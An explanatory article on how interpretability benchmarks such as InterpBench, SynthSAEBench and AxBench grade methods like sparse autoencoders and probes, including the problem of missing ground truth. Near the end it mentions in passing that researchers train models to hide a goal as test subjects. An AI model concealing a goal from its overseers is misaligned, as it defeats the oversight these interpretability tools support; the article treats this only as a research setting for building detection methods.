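# How interpretability benchmarks shape what the field counts as progress

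## What is an interpretability benchmark, and why is it hard to build?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. People design a network's training procedure, but training sets the network's millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Safety motivates much of the work on closing this gap, because researchers hope that looking inside a model will reveal dangerous behaviour that tests of its outputs miss.

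An interpretability benchmark is a fixed set of models, data and scoring rules for comparing methods that explain neural networks. It grades the methods rather than the model, unlike a benchmark of mathematics questions. AxBench covers methods that detect and steer concepts, and SAEBench covers sparse autoencoders, a popular family of tools. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task. Such benchmarks are hard to build because of the way networks appear to store information.

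### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, a vector called an activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many interpretability papers use, has 26 layers, and each activation passed between them has 2,304 entries.

A neuron, the smallest computing unit of a network, is easier to interpret if it responds to one recognisable thing. Some neurons in image models do, such as those that respond to curves. This seems to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

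They therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French. The usual assumption, which goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation $x$ is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$x \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_m f_m$$

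Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature is present, with zero meaning it is absent. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They used the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and affect the model's behaviour. Benchmark designers have to choose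 one of these meanings before they can score anything.

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let some of their directions overlap, and this arrangement is superposition. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Take an activation with only two entries and three features, the amounts of red, green and blue, and place their directions 120 degrees apart:

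$$\text{red} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{green} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{blue} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

We read a feature back by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Pure green correctly gives a reading of 1 for green, but it also gives −0.5 for both red and blue, which are absent. These false readings are called interference. A network can remove them with a ReLU, an operation that sets negative numbers to zero.

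Features are harder to recover when several are present together. Red and green at full strength are recovered as 0.5 each, which identifies the right colours but understates their amounts. White, with all three colours at full strength, has the activation (0, 0), the same as black. A dark red with the amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with (1, 2/3, 2/3) share the activation (1/3, 0), so no method can tell them apart from the activation alone. But if at most two of the three colours are ever present at once, each activation corresponds to exactly one mixture. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs. Text is plausibly sparse, since few sentences concern both chess and tax law.

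Elhage and colleagues observed this trade in small networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. More dimensions leave room for far more features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, a model like Gemma-2-2B may hold many more features than its 2,304 dimensions, and nobody knows how many or which.

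### The methods that benchmarks compare

Supervised methods start with labelled examples of a concept that someone has already named. A probe is a simple classifier on a model's activations $x$. It is usually linear, computing $w \cdot x + b$ and predicting the concept when the result is above a threshold, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to the labels. Difference-in-means needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept from the average of those with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. Researchers often score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

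Neither method can turn up a concept that nobody thought to label. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an unsupervised method meant to do so. It is a small separate network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it has two steps:

$$z = f(W^{enc} x + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec} z + b^{dec}$$

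The first step, the encoder, turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number for each dictionary entry. Researchers call these entries latents. The function $f$, often a ReLU, sets many of the numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation: each column of $W^{dec}$ is the direction of one latent, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, weighted by $z$, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

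$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\ \right]$$

which averages over many activations. Its left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. With no pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with more latents than the activation has entries could simply copy its input and separate nothing. With too much, the reconstruction suffers. The usual summary of where an SAE sits on this scale is L0, the average number of latents active on one token. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values instead. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, 32 for every entry of the activation, at L0 values from 80 to 320.

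In the colour example, an ideal SAE with three latents would find the three directions at 120 degrees. Researchers hope something similar happens in a real model. But the loss has terms only for reconstruction and sparsity, not for matching the network's own features, so a latent may not match one.

A direction that predicts a concept may play no part in what the model does, so researchers test this by intervening. In steering, they change the activation while the model runs, typically by adding a multiple of the direction, and watch the output. If adding a supposed "French" direction makes the model reply in French, the direction at least has the expected effect.

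Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. Suppose a model answers "2 × (1 + 4)" with 10 and "3 × (2 + 5)" with 21, and a researcher suspects that a certain activation holds the sum inside the bracket. If so, copying that activation from the second run into the first should change the first answer to 2 × 7 = 14. The bracket sum is a causal variable, an intermediate quantity in a hypothesised algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method, learns from many such swaps which subspace of an activation holds the variable. Patching also helps researchers find circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out a task.

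### The missing answer key

An ordinary benchmark includes the correct answers. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, for instance, consists of grade-school science questions with four options each, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Mueller and colleagues measured 93% on the easy set and 79% on the hard one for Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Such tests have well-known faults. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists test questions that leaked into training data and models that exploit superficial shortcuts. These faults raise doubts about how a model reached its answer, but the correct answer itself is seldom in doubt.

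The equivalent key for an SAE would be a list of all the features of Gemma-2-2B, with their directions and the inputs where each is present. No such list exists. People can't produce it by labeling, because a network may represent things people have no words for and may fail to represent things they care about.

Linear probes can't reliably show which features a network represents or uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two on-off features that share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The best linear probe explains half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare enough. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. Linear probes can also recover many properties from networks with random weights, so a good score is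 weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

Another difficulty is that "correct" can mean several things. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that the activation contains some information about the feature, and the second is that a given kind of decoder can read the feature accurately. The next three are that a method has found the feature's actual direction, that the model behaves the same when reconstructions replace its activations, and that interventions on the feature change behaviour by the supposed route. The most demanding is that the whole account predicts results it was not fitted to. Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support another, so even a complete list of features would settle only some of them.

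Benchmark builders have found three substitutes for the key.

A researcher can build in ground truth by constructing the thing to be explained. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) defines 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, arranges 10,880 of them in hierarchies, and mixes the features into artificial activations. Researchers can then match each SAE latent to a true feature and count how often the two are active together. A similar approach works for circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to implement a circuit they had specified, so they knew exactly which connections a method should find.

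Only tests on artificial data with known features give answers that are plainly right or wrong. In one such test, with 3,200 features, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On a real model, they could have measured the explained variance but not the share of features recovered, because the true features are unknown. These tests are less realistic, however, because researchers construct the artificial activations as sums of feature directions, and the field is still trying to find out whether real activations have this structure.

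**Proxy metrics on real models.** The alternative is to keep the real model and measure properties that good features should have. If latents match features, they should reconstruct activations well, a person or another language model should be able to describe them, and a handful of them should be enough to detect a named concept. SAEBench collects eight such measures. However, latents can score well on a measure like these without matching features, and the gap between 71% and 7–9% shows how badly a plausible proxy can mislead.

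Researchers can test some proxies on artificial data, where they can compute an SAE's true quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this for three of them. Two others can't be tested this way, because automated descriptions of latents need real text, and RAVEL, a test of targeted edits to a model's knowledge, needs a real language model to edit. Researchers still have only arguments that scores on those two reflect SAE quality.

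A benchmark can also test whether a method helps people with a practical task, leaving aside whether it finds true features. Barez and colleagues define this benefit as the chance that a person correctly predicts a model's behaviour with an explanation, minus the chance without one. They define a similar quantity for fixing errors.

In earlier tests of this kind, investigators could often get the hidden information by questioning the model, which left nothing for the interpretability method to add. *Pando* (2026) uses models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree and that were trained to give faithful explanations, unfaithful ones or none. It limits the number of queries and scores a method only on how much it improves predictions made without looking inside the model. This kind of test is the substitute closest to what safety researchers want, but a good score doesn't show that the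 method's account of the network is correct, because the method can help for other reasons. Success at one task also may not carry over to the next.

### How researchers judged methods before shared benchmarks

For a long time, interpretability researchers relied mainly on well-chosen examples as evidence. In the mid-2010s, they went through the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and reported the ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. These were real discoveries, but readers had no way to tell how many of the other neurons made no sense.

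Quantitative metrics came later, and researchers often chose their own. Mueller and colleagues complain that new methods were compared with older ones in ad hoc evaluations, using metrics that may not generalise. Researchers also meant different things by the "faithfulness" of a circuit. Some measured whether its parts help the model do a task, while others counted any part with an effect, including parts that make performance worse.

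A clear warning about relying on examples came from image classification. A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to a network's decision, and people tended to judge these maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the networks had learned remained. If a map explains the network, it should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

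Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps as layers were randomized. The result for Integrated Gradients, another popular method, was less clear. A rank correlation that accounted for the sign of each pixel's score fell to zero almost immediately, but anyone judging by eye would have missed the change because the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized.

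In a companion test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) later counted only two of the tested methods as passing in full. But Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the outcome of the weight test depends on the distribution of the data, and *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) concludes from their work that nobody should rank saliency methods by this test alone. Passing it shows that the map depends on the weights, not that the map is a correct explanation. Still, a method that fails the test is hard to defend, and the random baseline applies to any interpretability score.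 Before crediting a method with a result, one should know what the same procedure yields when its learned parts are random.

Shared benchmarks end some of this improvisation. *MIB* fixes the tasks, the models and the inputs for patching, keeps a private test set, and ranks submissions on public leaderboards. Someone still has to decide what to measure, and everyone who wants to be ranked must accept that decision. Mueller and colleagues, who created *MIB*, call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Theirs rewards the precise location of mechanisms, confirmed by intervention, and does not score whether a person understands the result. Barez and colleagues recommend five dimensions, including stability across repeated training runs and usefulness to people, and concede that any threshold for success may be arbitrary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of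 Evaluation* (2026) proposes falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and rates SAEs as failing on reproducibility and probes as passing. A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

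## What can be learned from models whose inner workings are known?

Test models with built-in ground truth differ in how much their makers know for certain and in how closely they resemble ordinary language models.

### Compiled programs and trained circuits

Researchers can be most certain of a network's algorithm when they write it themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both read from the activation that passes from layer to layer and add their results to it. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to these two parts. Its elementwise operations change the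 value at each position, as an MLP does, and its select-aggregate operations average the values at selected positions, as attention does.

One such program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", an elementwise operation marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1. A select-aggregate operation then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. To compile the program, Tracr draws a graph of its operations and lists the values each can take. It replaces every operation with a ready-made attention or MLP block, and arranges the blocks in layers so that none runs before its inputs are ready. It then reserves separate dimensions of the activation for each variable and writes out the weights. The model has 14 dimensions, of which 12 describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Anyone can check whether an interpretability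 method finds the dimensions for the mark and the fraction.

Tracr provides test models with known inner workings, but no rule for scoring interpretability methods on them. Lindner and colleagues used these models mainly to study superposition. When they compressed the compiled models into fewer dimensions, the models dropped unneeded features, and less important features overlapped, much as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

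Compiled transformers look little like trained ones, however. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition until someone compresses them. A method might do well or badly on them for that reason alone. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the programs but trained new networks to carry them out.

Interchange intervention training uses activation patching as a training signal. To train a somewhat larger transformer to match a compiled model, researchers first assign each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and each MLP of the compiled model to a counterpart in the larger one. They then run both models on one input, patch a matched part in each with its activations from a run on another input, and penalise the larger model if the two outputs differ.

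The procedure has a loophole, because it never patches the parts outside the circuit. Suppose the network should compute 3*x* + 2 and the assigned part does so, while two other parts compute *x* and −*x*, which cancel. The network passes every test on the assigned part, yet patching only one of the other two changes the output, so parts outside the supposed circuit also affect the result. Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also patching the unassigned parts during training and penalising any change in the output. They trained each of their main models until it passed both kinds of test every time on held-out inputs.

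The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers. In 85 of them, the circuit comes from a RASP program. The other implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The score is an AUROC over connections, with the true circuit's connections as the positive examples.

ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, performed best on the 16 models in the original evaluation. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts (*p* ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that people had found by hand, found no clear difference between them. A version of edge attribution patching (EAP) that uses integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

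Plain EAP did poorly on InterpBench, probably because it estimates the effect of a patch from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the model. Gupta and colleagues found that these gradients were very small in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to pass every test. If so, EAP's low score is partly a result of how the InterpBench models were trained.

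Gupta and colleagues also checked how realistic their models were and how certain they could be of the circuits. The weights they examined had a distribution much closer than Tracr's to that of an ordinarily trained network, and ACDC behaved on the new models more as it does on ordinary ones. Replacing activations with their averages affected the output only for parts inside the circuit, but replacing them with zeros also showed effects from parts outside it. Researchers widely distrust replacement with zeros, but Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true.

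InterpBench is still in use. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of its circuits to test AI agents. The agent receives each circuit and must work out the role of every component. The circuits have 163 components in total.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten of the circuits to test a scoring rule instead of a method. Researchers usually judge a circuit in an ordinary model by its faithfulness, meaning how well the output survives when they replace all activations outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues swapped some components of each known circuit for others to make rivals of the same size, then checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the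 worse circuit scored higher in at most 9.3% of comparisons with the known one. When the replacements were zeros, the figure reached 77.2% on one task. On another, the circuits that wrongly scored higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits they were compared with.

InterpBench's models were never trained with zeros, so they may exaggerate the problem. But the error rate with zeros was also 55.6% for a circuit people found in a pretrained language model, so the problem isn't confined to InterpBench's models.

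### Board positions and black-box functions

InterpBench models each do one small task and have too few features to test sparse autoencoders. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) instead used models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. Nobody imposed an algorithm on these models or showed them a board. Still, the chess model's moves are legal 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the position from its activations, so it evidently represents the board.

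The position supplies a catalogue of candidate features, such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess there are 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 of them, one for each square and type of piece. Karvonen and colleagues treated each latent as a detector that is on when its value exceeds some fraction of its maximum. They graded it by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of its detections that are right) with recall *R* (the share of true cases it detects):

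$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Their coverage score takes the best F1 that any latent achieves for each property in the catalogue $\mathcal{G}$, and averages over the properties:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\text{latent } i \text{ at threshold } t;\ g)$$

Board reconstruction, their other score, measures how well the latents together predict the state of the board. They use 1,000 games to find every latent that indicates some property with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 new games, they predict that a property holds whenever any of its latents is active, then compute the F1 score of the resulting board.

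| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best results among more than 500 SAEs for each game. SAEs for the trained models score far above those for the random ones, so they pick up something that the models learned. The gap between 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for board reconstruction can arise when latents have high precision but low recall. For example, a latent that responds to a knight on f3 only in certain common positions adds little to coverage, but many such latents together can rebuild most of the board. The two scores also differed between SAEs of different sizes that looked equally good by reconstruction error and sparsity.

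However, the researchers wrote the catalogue, and the model divides the board up differently. Latents usually tracked "my piece" and "the opponent's piece" instead of white and black. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using only activations from just before white's move. If they had not known about it, good latents would have scored badly.

Methods that describe model components in words can be tested against a different kind of known answer. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides over 2,000 functions meant to resemble such components, and lets language models query them without seeing the code. Some are formulas or operations on strings. Others imitate a neuron that responds to a concept, or a module that stores facts, such as the capitals of all countries except those in Asia. A language model instructed to follow each function's rule produces the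 outputs for this second group.

In one case, the function's hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 tested words it chose itself, and the function returned 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle" and 0.0004 for "boat". After a few more rounds, GPT-4 correctly described the function as responding to ground vehicles.

The scoring depends on the type of function. For a formula, the interpreter writes code, which passes if its squared error is below a tenth of the function's mean squared value. For a string operation, the code's outputs must match exactly. To test a description in words, a separate model uses it to pick the function's real behaviour out of three examples, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4 passed on 33% of the formulas. On string operations, it scored 23% on the code test and 82% on the description test. A vague description can be enough to pick out the right example,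 so the 82% is much weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

The best agent tested on FIND failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. This 2023 result is weak evidence about current models. The difference between 23% and 82% concerns the tests, so it is less dated. FIND also covers only what a function does, and two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

### Artificial activations: SynthSAEBench

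SAE researchers had long tested their ideas on toy data, often with fewer than ten independent features and a new set-up for each paper. In February 2026, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released *SynthSAEBench*, a larger synthetic benchmark that researchers could share. It generates activations directly from known features, without using a network.

In the standard configuration, the 16,384 feature directions start as random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, and an optimiser nudges them apart. The average cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour is still about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

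Features also depend on each other, as they presumably do in language. About two thirds of them are arranged in 128 trees, in which each feature has four children down to a depth of three (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree). "Dog" might be a child of "animal", and "golden retriever" a child of "dog". Firing rates, meaning how often each feature is present, follow a power law like that of word frequencies, ranging from 40% of activations down to 0.05%.

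Sampling one activation takes five steps:

1. Draw a number $g_i$ for every feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The numbers are weakly correlated, so some features tend to appear together.
2. Mark feature $i$ as present if $g_i$ exceeds $\tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is its firing rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A rate of 40% gives a threshold of 0.25, and a rate of 0.05% gives 3.29.
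3. Give each present feature a strength $c_i = \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i)$, where $\epsilon_i$ is fresh noise. The average strength $\mu_i$ falls from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest.
4. Apply the hierarchy. A child disappears if its parent is absent, and at most one child of the same parent survives. The survivor's strength rises and falls with the parent's.
5. Add up the directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant: $a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$.

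The fourth step removes features, so the sampler raises the children's initial rates to compensate. A typical activation contains about 34 features. The SAE under test receives only $a$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because they assume that SAEs for real models are always too narrow too.

Two scores compare the trained SAE with the truth. The audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls them GT-MCC and GT-F1. GT-MCC is about directions. It pairs latents with true features one to one, in whichever way gives the highest total similarity, and averages the similarity of the pairs. With $L$ latents, $N$ features, and latent directions $w_j$ of length 1,

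$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

GT-F1 measures how reliably latents activate when, and only when, their matching features are present. It matches each latent to its most similar feature, computes the latent's F1 score as a detector of that feature, and averages the scores over latents.

Take an SAE with three latents and three true features at right angles, "animal", "dog" and "tax". Suppose latent A has the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), a blend of animal and dog, while B and C point exactly along animal and tax. The similarities are then:

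| | Animal | Dog | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Latent B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B are both most similar to animal, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing A with dog, B with animal and C with tax gives 0.6 + 1 + 1 = 2.6. Pairing A with animal and B with dog instead would give a total of 1.8. GT-MCC is therefore 2.6 / 3 ≈ 0.87.

For GT-F1, A's match is still animal. Suppose animal is present in five activations out of ten, and A is active in four, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/5, and its F1 is 0.9 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67. If B and C are always right, GT-F1 is (0.67 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.89. GT-F1 does not penalise the lack of a latent for dog alone. *SynthSAEBench* has a separate uniqueness score for that, the number of different features that latents match best divided by the number of latents, which is 2/3 here.

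The matching rule can change the result considerably. Korznikov and colleagues, whose SAEs recovered so few features in their own synthetic test, counted a feature as found if any latent had a similarity above 0.8 to it. By that rule, the small SAE above finds two of three features, or 67%. Shi and colleagues point out that the generators also differ. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs as many latents as there were features, but packed 3,200 features into only 100 dimensions. Their 7–9% is therefore not directly comparable to a GT-MCC from SynthSAEBench.

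### What SynthSAEBench found

None of the five SAE designs in the original study came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that the first few capture the most general features, did best on both scores, with a GT-F1 of about 0.88. They did so despite poor reconstruction, a mismatch that also appears when researchers test them on language models. Two popular designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, performed nearly equally, which also matches experience with language models.

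The benchmark reproduces other known SAE failings. Allowing more latents to be active raises recall but lowers precision. Correlated features make the activations easier to reconstruct but make the latents slightly worse detectors, presumably because a single latent can blend features that occur together. Supervised probes reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, well above any SAE in the study, which shows that the activations contained the information in linear form but the SAEs did not extract it as cleanly.

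These failures matter because the data are sparse sums of fixed directions, exactly as SAEs assume. The common defence that real features may not be simple directions therefore can't explain them.

The study's most original finding concerns Matching Pursuit SAEs. An ordinary SAE chooses all its latents in one step. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains:

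$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w \cdot r_t)\, w$$

where $r_t$ is the remainder after $t$ rounds and $w$ is the direction of the chosen latent. This gave the best reconstructions of any design but poor scores for recovering features. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which forces the features to overlap more. Other SAEs then reconstructed the activations less well, as one would expect. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them *better*, while both of their feature scores fell.

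The proposed explanation is that the repeated search exploits accidental overlaps between directions. Once a few latents are in use, another latent usually happens to point partly along the remainder, and adding it reduces the error whether or not a corresponding feature is present.

Higher scores on SynthSAEBench do not guarantee better SAEs for language models. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes giving the benchmark to Anthropic's model Claude and asking it to raise the scores. With some hints, Claude raised GT-F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and GT-MCC from 0.78 to 0.84 within about two days. One change was an encoder, adapted from a 2010 paper, that uses the remaining error to correct its first choice of latents once. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well, a problem similar to the one with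 Matching Pursuit.

Chanin has not been able to show that the gains carry over to language models. The new encoder seemed to break on them at the setting that worked best on the artificial data. With a gentler setting, the available metrics were too noisy to show whether it helped. Chanin suspects that Claude fitted the encoder's design too closely to this one synthetic model, and plans a set of models with varied properties.

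### Certainty or realism

Zach Furman describes the underlying dilemma in an exchange about InterpBench on the forum LessWrong (*All of Zach Furman's Comments + Replies*). Researchers who train a model realistically don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force a particular algorithm on it, they have to worry whether the algorithm, or the training that forced it, is realistic. Furman thinks such tests are very worthwhile, but he doubts that raising a score on InterpBench can substitute for careful science in the way that raising a score on a test of model abilities sometimes can.

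The board-game models developed their internal structure naturally during training, whereas researchers imposed the structure in Tracr, InterpBench and SynthSAEBench. Researchers who train models to hide a goal face the same dilemma between natural and imposed structure.

In the same exchange, a member of the InterpBench team argued that known answers at least make the problem smaller. On this view, researchers need only make the test model realistic enough, which they can do gradually, rather than guard against every possible source of error. Two results give this some support. InterpBench's models are measurably closer to ordinary networks than Tracr's, and SynthSAEBench ranks SAE designs much as tests on language models do, although nobody designed its data to produce that ranking.

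It is harder to say what counts as "realistic enough", because researchers can compare a test model with real ones only on properties they can measure in both. They can't measure how many features a language model has or how those features are arranged. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that they do not know how to set several of their parameters. The benchmark's results may also match those from real models only for methods that nobody has tuned to it. The designs that SynthSAEBench ranked correctly came from work on language models, whereas Claude's came from optimising against SynthSAEBench itself.

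Both teams make a more modest claim, that a method that fails in these easy conditions is unlikely to work in harder ones. This is mostly reasonable, but an artificial model can be harder than a real one in some way its builders overlooked. For example, the tiny gradients in InterpBench seem to have handicapped EAP. A failure is therefore stronger evidence against a method if it persists when the test is changed. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, firing rates and depth of the hierarchy, the Matryoshka design generally kept its lead. But when they made feature strengths vary widely, the oldest and simplest design had the best GT-MCC.

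Furman's dilemma is weakest against results that appear on both sides of it. In the chess model, which learned from human games, for most board properties no SAE latent matched the property nearly as well as a linear probe did. In SynthSAEBench, where the features are linear directions by definition, probes again beat every SAE in the original study. Doubts about what the chess model really represents and doubts about the realism of the artificial data each apply to only one of these results.

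## What do concept detection and steering benchmarks measure?

AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on ordinary language models rather than on test models with built-in answers, which are all small or artificial. To get labelled text, it gives a language model a short description of a concept, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment", and has it write some passages that express the concept and some that don't. It tests each method on concept detection, which means telling the two kinds of passage apart, and on steering, which means making the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated requests. In the first results, published in January 2025, sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods on both tasks.

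### How AxBench makes its data

The concepts come from SAEs themselves. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts descriptions of the latents in GemmaScope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma-2 models. Language models wrote most of these descriptions from text that activates each latent. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

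This gives SAEs an advantage, because every concept on the list has a latent that supposedly represents it. But it also makes their scores depend on the descriptions. Wu and colleagues concede that many descriptions are shallow and tied to particular words, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

Each concept has 144 training examples. In the 72 positive examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answers a request, such as one to explain why some people choose private schools, and works the concept into its answer. In the 72 negative examples, the Gemma model under test answers requests normally. All concepts share the same negative examples, and the training data for one concept cost less than a cent.

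The test set has about 72 further examples per concept, including hard negatives. To make these, GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, looks for a second, unrelated meaning of each word, and writes a passage that uses the word in that sense. For the concept of banking, a hard negative could be a passage about a river bank. A method that reacts to single words should wrongly detect the concept in such passages, especially since the training set contains none.

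### How AxBench scores detection and steering

A detector gives every token a score. AxBench defines a passage's score as the highest of its token scores, though the paper's results section mentions an average. It then computes the AUROC for each concept.

Steering has no labels to check against, so GPT-4o-mini acts as a judge. The Gemma model answers ten everyday requests per concept while a method changes its activations. The judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept ($c$), whether it relates to the request ($i$), and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings,

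$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

and is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A fluent passage about the concept that ignores the request therefore earns nothing, and neither does a perfect answer that leaves the concept out.

A single answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since every nonzero score is between 1 and 2, the SAE average of 0.165 means that only about 8–17% of SAE answers scored above zero. For prompting, which averaged 0.894, the share is between about 45% and 89%.

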